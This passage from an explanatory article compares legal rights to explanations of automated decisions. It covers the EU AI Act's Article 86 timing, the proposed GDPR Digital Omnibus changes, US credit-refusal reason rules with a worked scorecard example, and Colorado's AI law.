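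It is unclear when people can start using this right. Regulation 2026/1744, which EU legislators adopted in July 2026 to simplify the AI Act, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

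On a literal reading, a refused applicant can therefore use Article 86 now. But the article applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that, until December 2027, none of its systems is legally high-risk and nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86.

Article 111 also supports the bank. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to organisations using it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Taken literally, this would exempt almost every system a bank uses today. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring the systems intended for their use into compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the postponed duties but gives no separate date for Article 86. Until a court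 or the legislators clarify the point, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

Enforcement is uncertain too. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking certain provisions of the Act, but Article 86 isn't one of them. Member states can still set their own penalties for other breaches, and people can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems.

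### Proposed changes to the GDPR

EU legislators are negotiating a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, that would change the GDPR. The European Commission's November 2025 version would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would permit more automation, though people would keep the right to contest the results. According to PPC Land, the Dutch government warned that some of the amendments go beyond simplification and threaten core principles of data protection.

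White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that national governments agreed their joint position in October 2026 and will now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. The present Article 22 applies until an agreed text takes effect.

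### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses an application must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, so the law forbids the most common placebo explanations. The duty covers refusals by people as well as machines. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders in guidance that the complexity of an algorithm doesn't excuse them from this duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

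Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system may pick out the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed, or compared with all applicants. These two baselines can give different answers. The original scorecard deducts 60 points for low income and 50 for high debt. Suppose that people who just passed lost an average of 48 points for income and 10 for debt, while applicants in general lost 18 and 30. Compared with people who just passed, the refused applicant lost 12 more points for income and 40 more for debt, so debt looks like the main reason. Compared with all applicants, they lost 42 more for income and 20 more for debt, so income looks like the main reason. The lender may lawfully use either method and doesn't have to say in the notice which one it used.

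The notice can also be very brief. The lender may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and doesn't have to explain why the factor matters. An applicant would know what to check but might not see what to change. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, however, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau that supplied it and to tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

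Colorado legislators went further in a 2024 AI law, which covered important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other matters as well as credit. As passed, it required organisations to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, state how the AI system contributed, and offer a chance to correct the data and appeal. In 2025, the legislators postponed its start.

### Which purposes do these laws serve?

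The laws are most useful to people who want to contest a decision about themselves. The Court of Justice treated this as the main purpose of the GDPR right, and the American rules on credit reports direct applicants to the most likely source of a factual error. The laws are less useful to people who want to plan ahead. A counterfactual can tell them what to change, and the Dutch draft would give them the main criteria before they apply, but an American lender can comply without giving any advice.

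None of these laws clearly obliges an organisation to justify its criteria to the person affected, so Vredenburgh's normative explanation remains mostly a moral demand. A loan applicant can learn that a recent change of address counted against them without learning why the lender thinks it should. The Dutch authority would require organisations to explain what their algorithm is meant to achieve. This would help, but an aim such as "to predict repayment" does little to justify using someone's address.

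Individual explanations also do little for an auditor looking for patterns. The answer the Finnish man received exposed a rule that affected many people, but only because the lender used sex and language directly. If it had used a postcode closely linked to language, his letter might have looked harmless. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will help auditors more, since they include documentation and record-keeping. Developers must also make systems clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the results, and enable human overseers to stay aware of the danger of over-reliance. Legislators postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027.

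The European rights to a personal explanation also depend on people knowing they can ask. In the Dutch authority's survey, nearly two in five respondents didn't know they could request human intervention in an automated decision. American lenders have to contact the applicants they refuse, including those who would never have thought to ask. A European applicant may be entitled to a fuller answer but has to request it, then wait up to a month, or three if the organisation decides the case is complicated.
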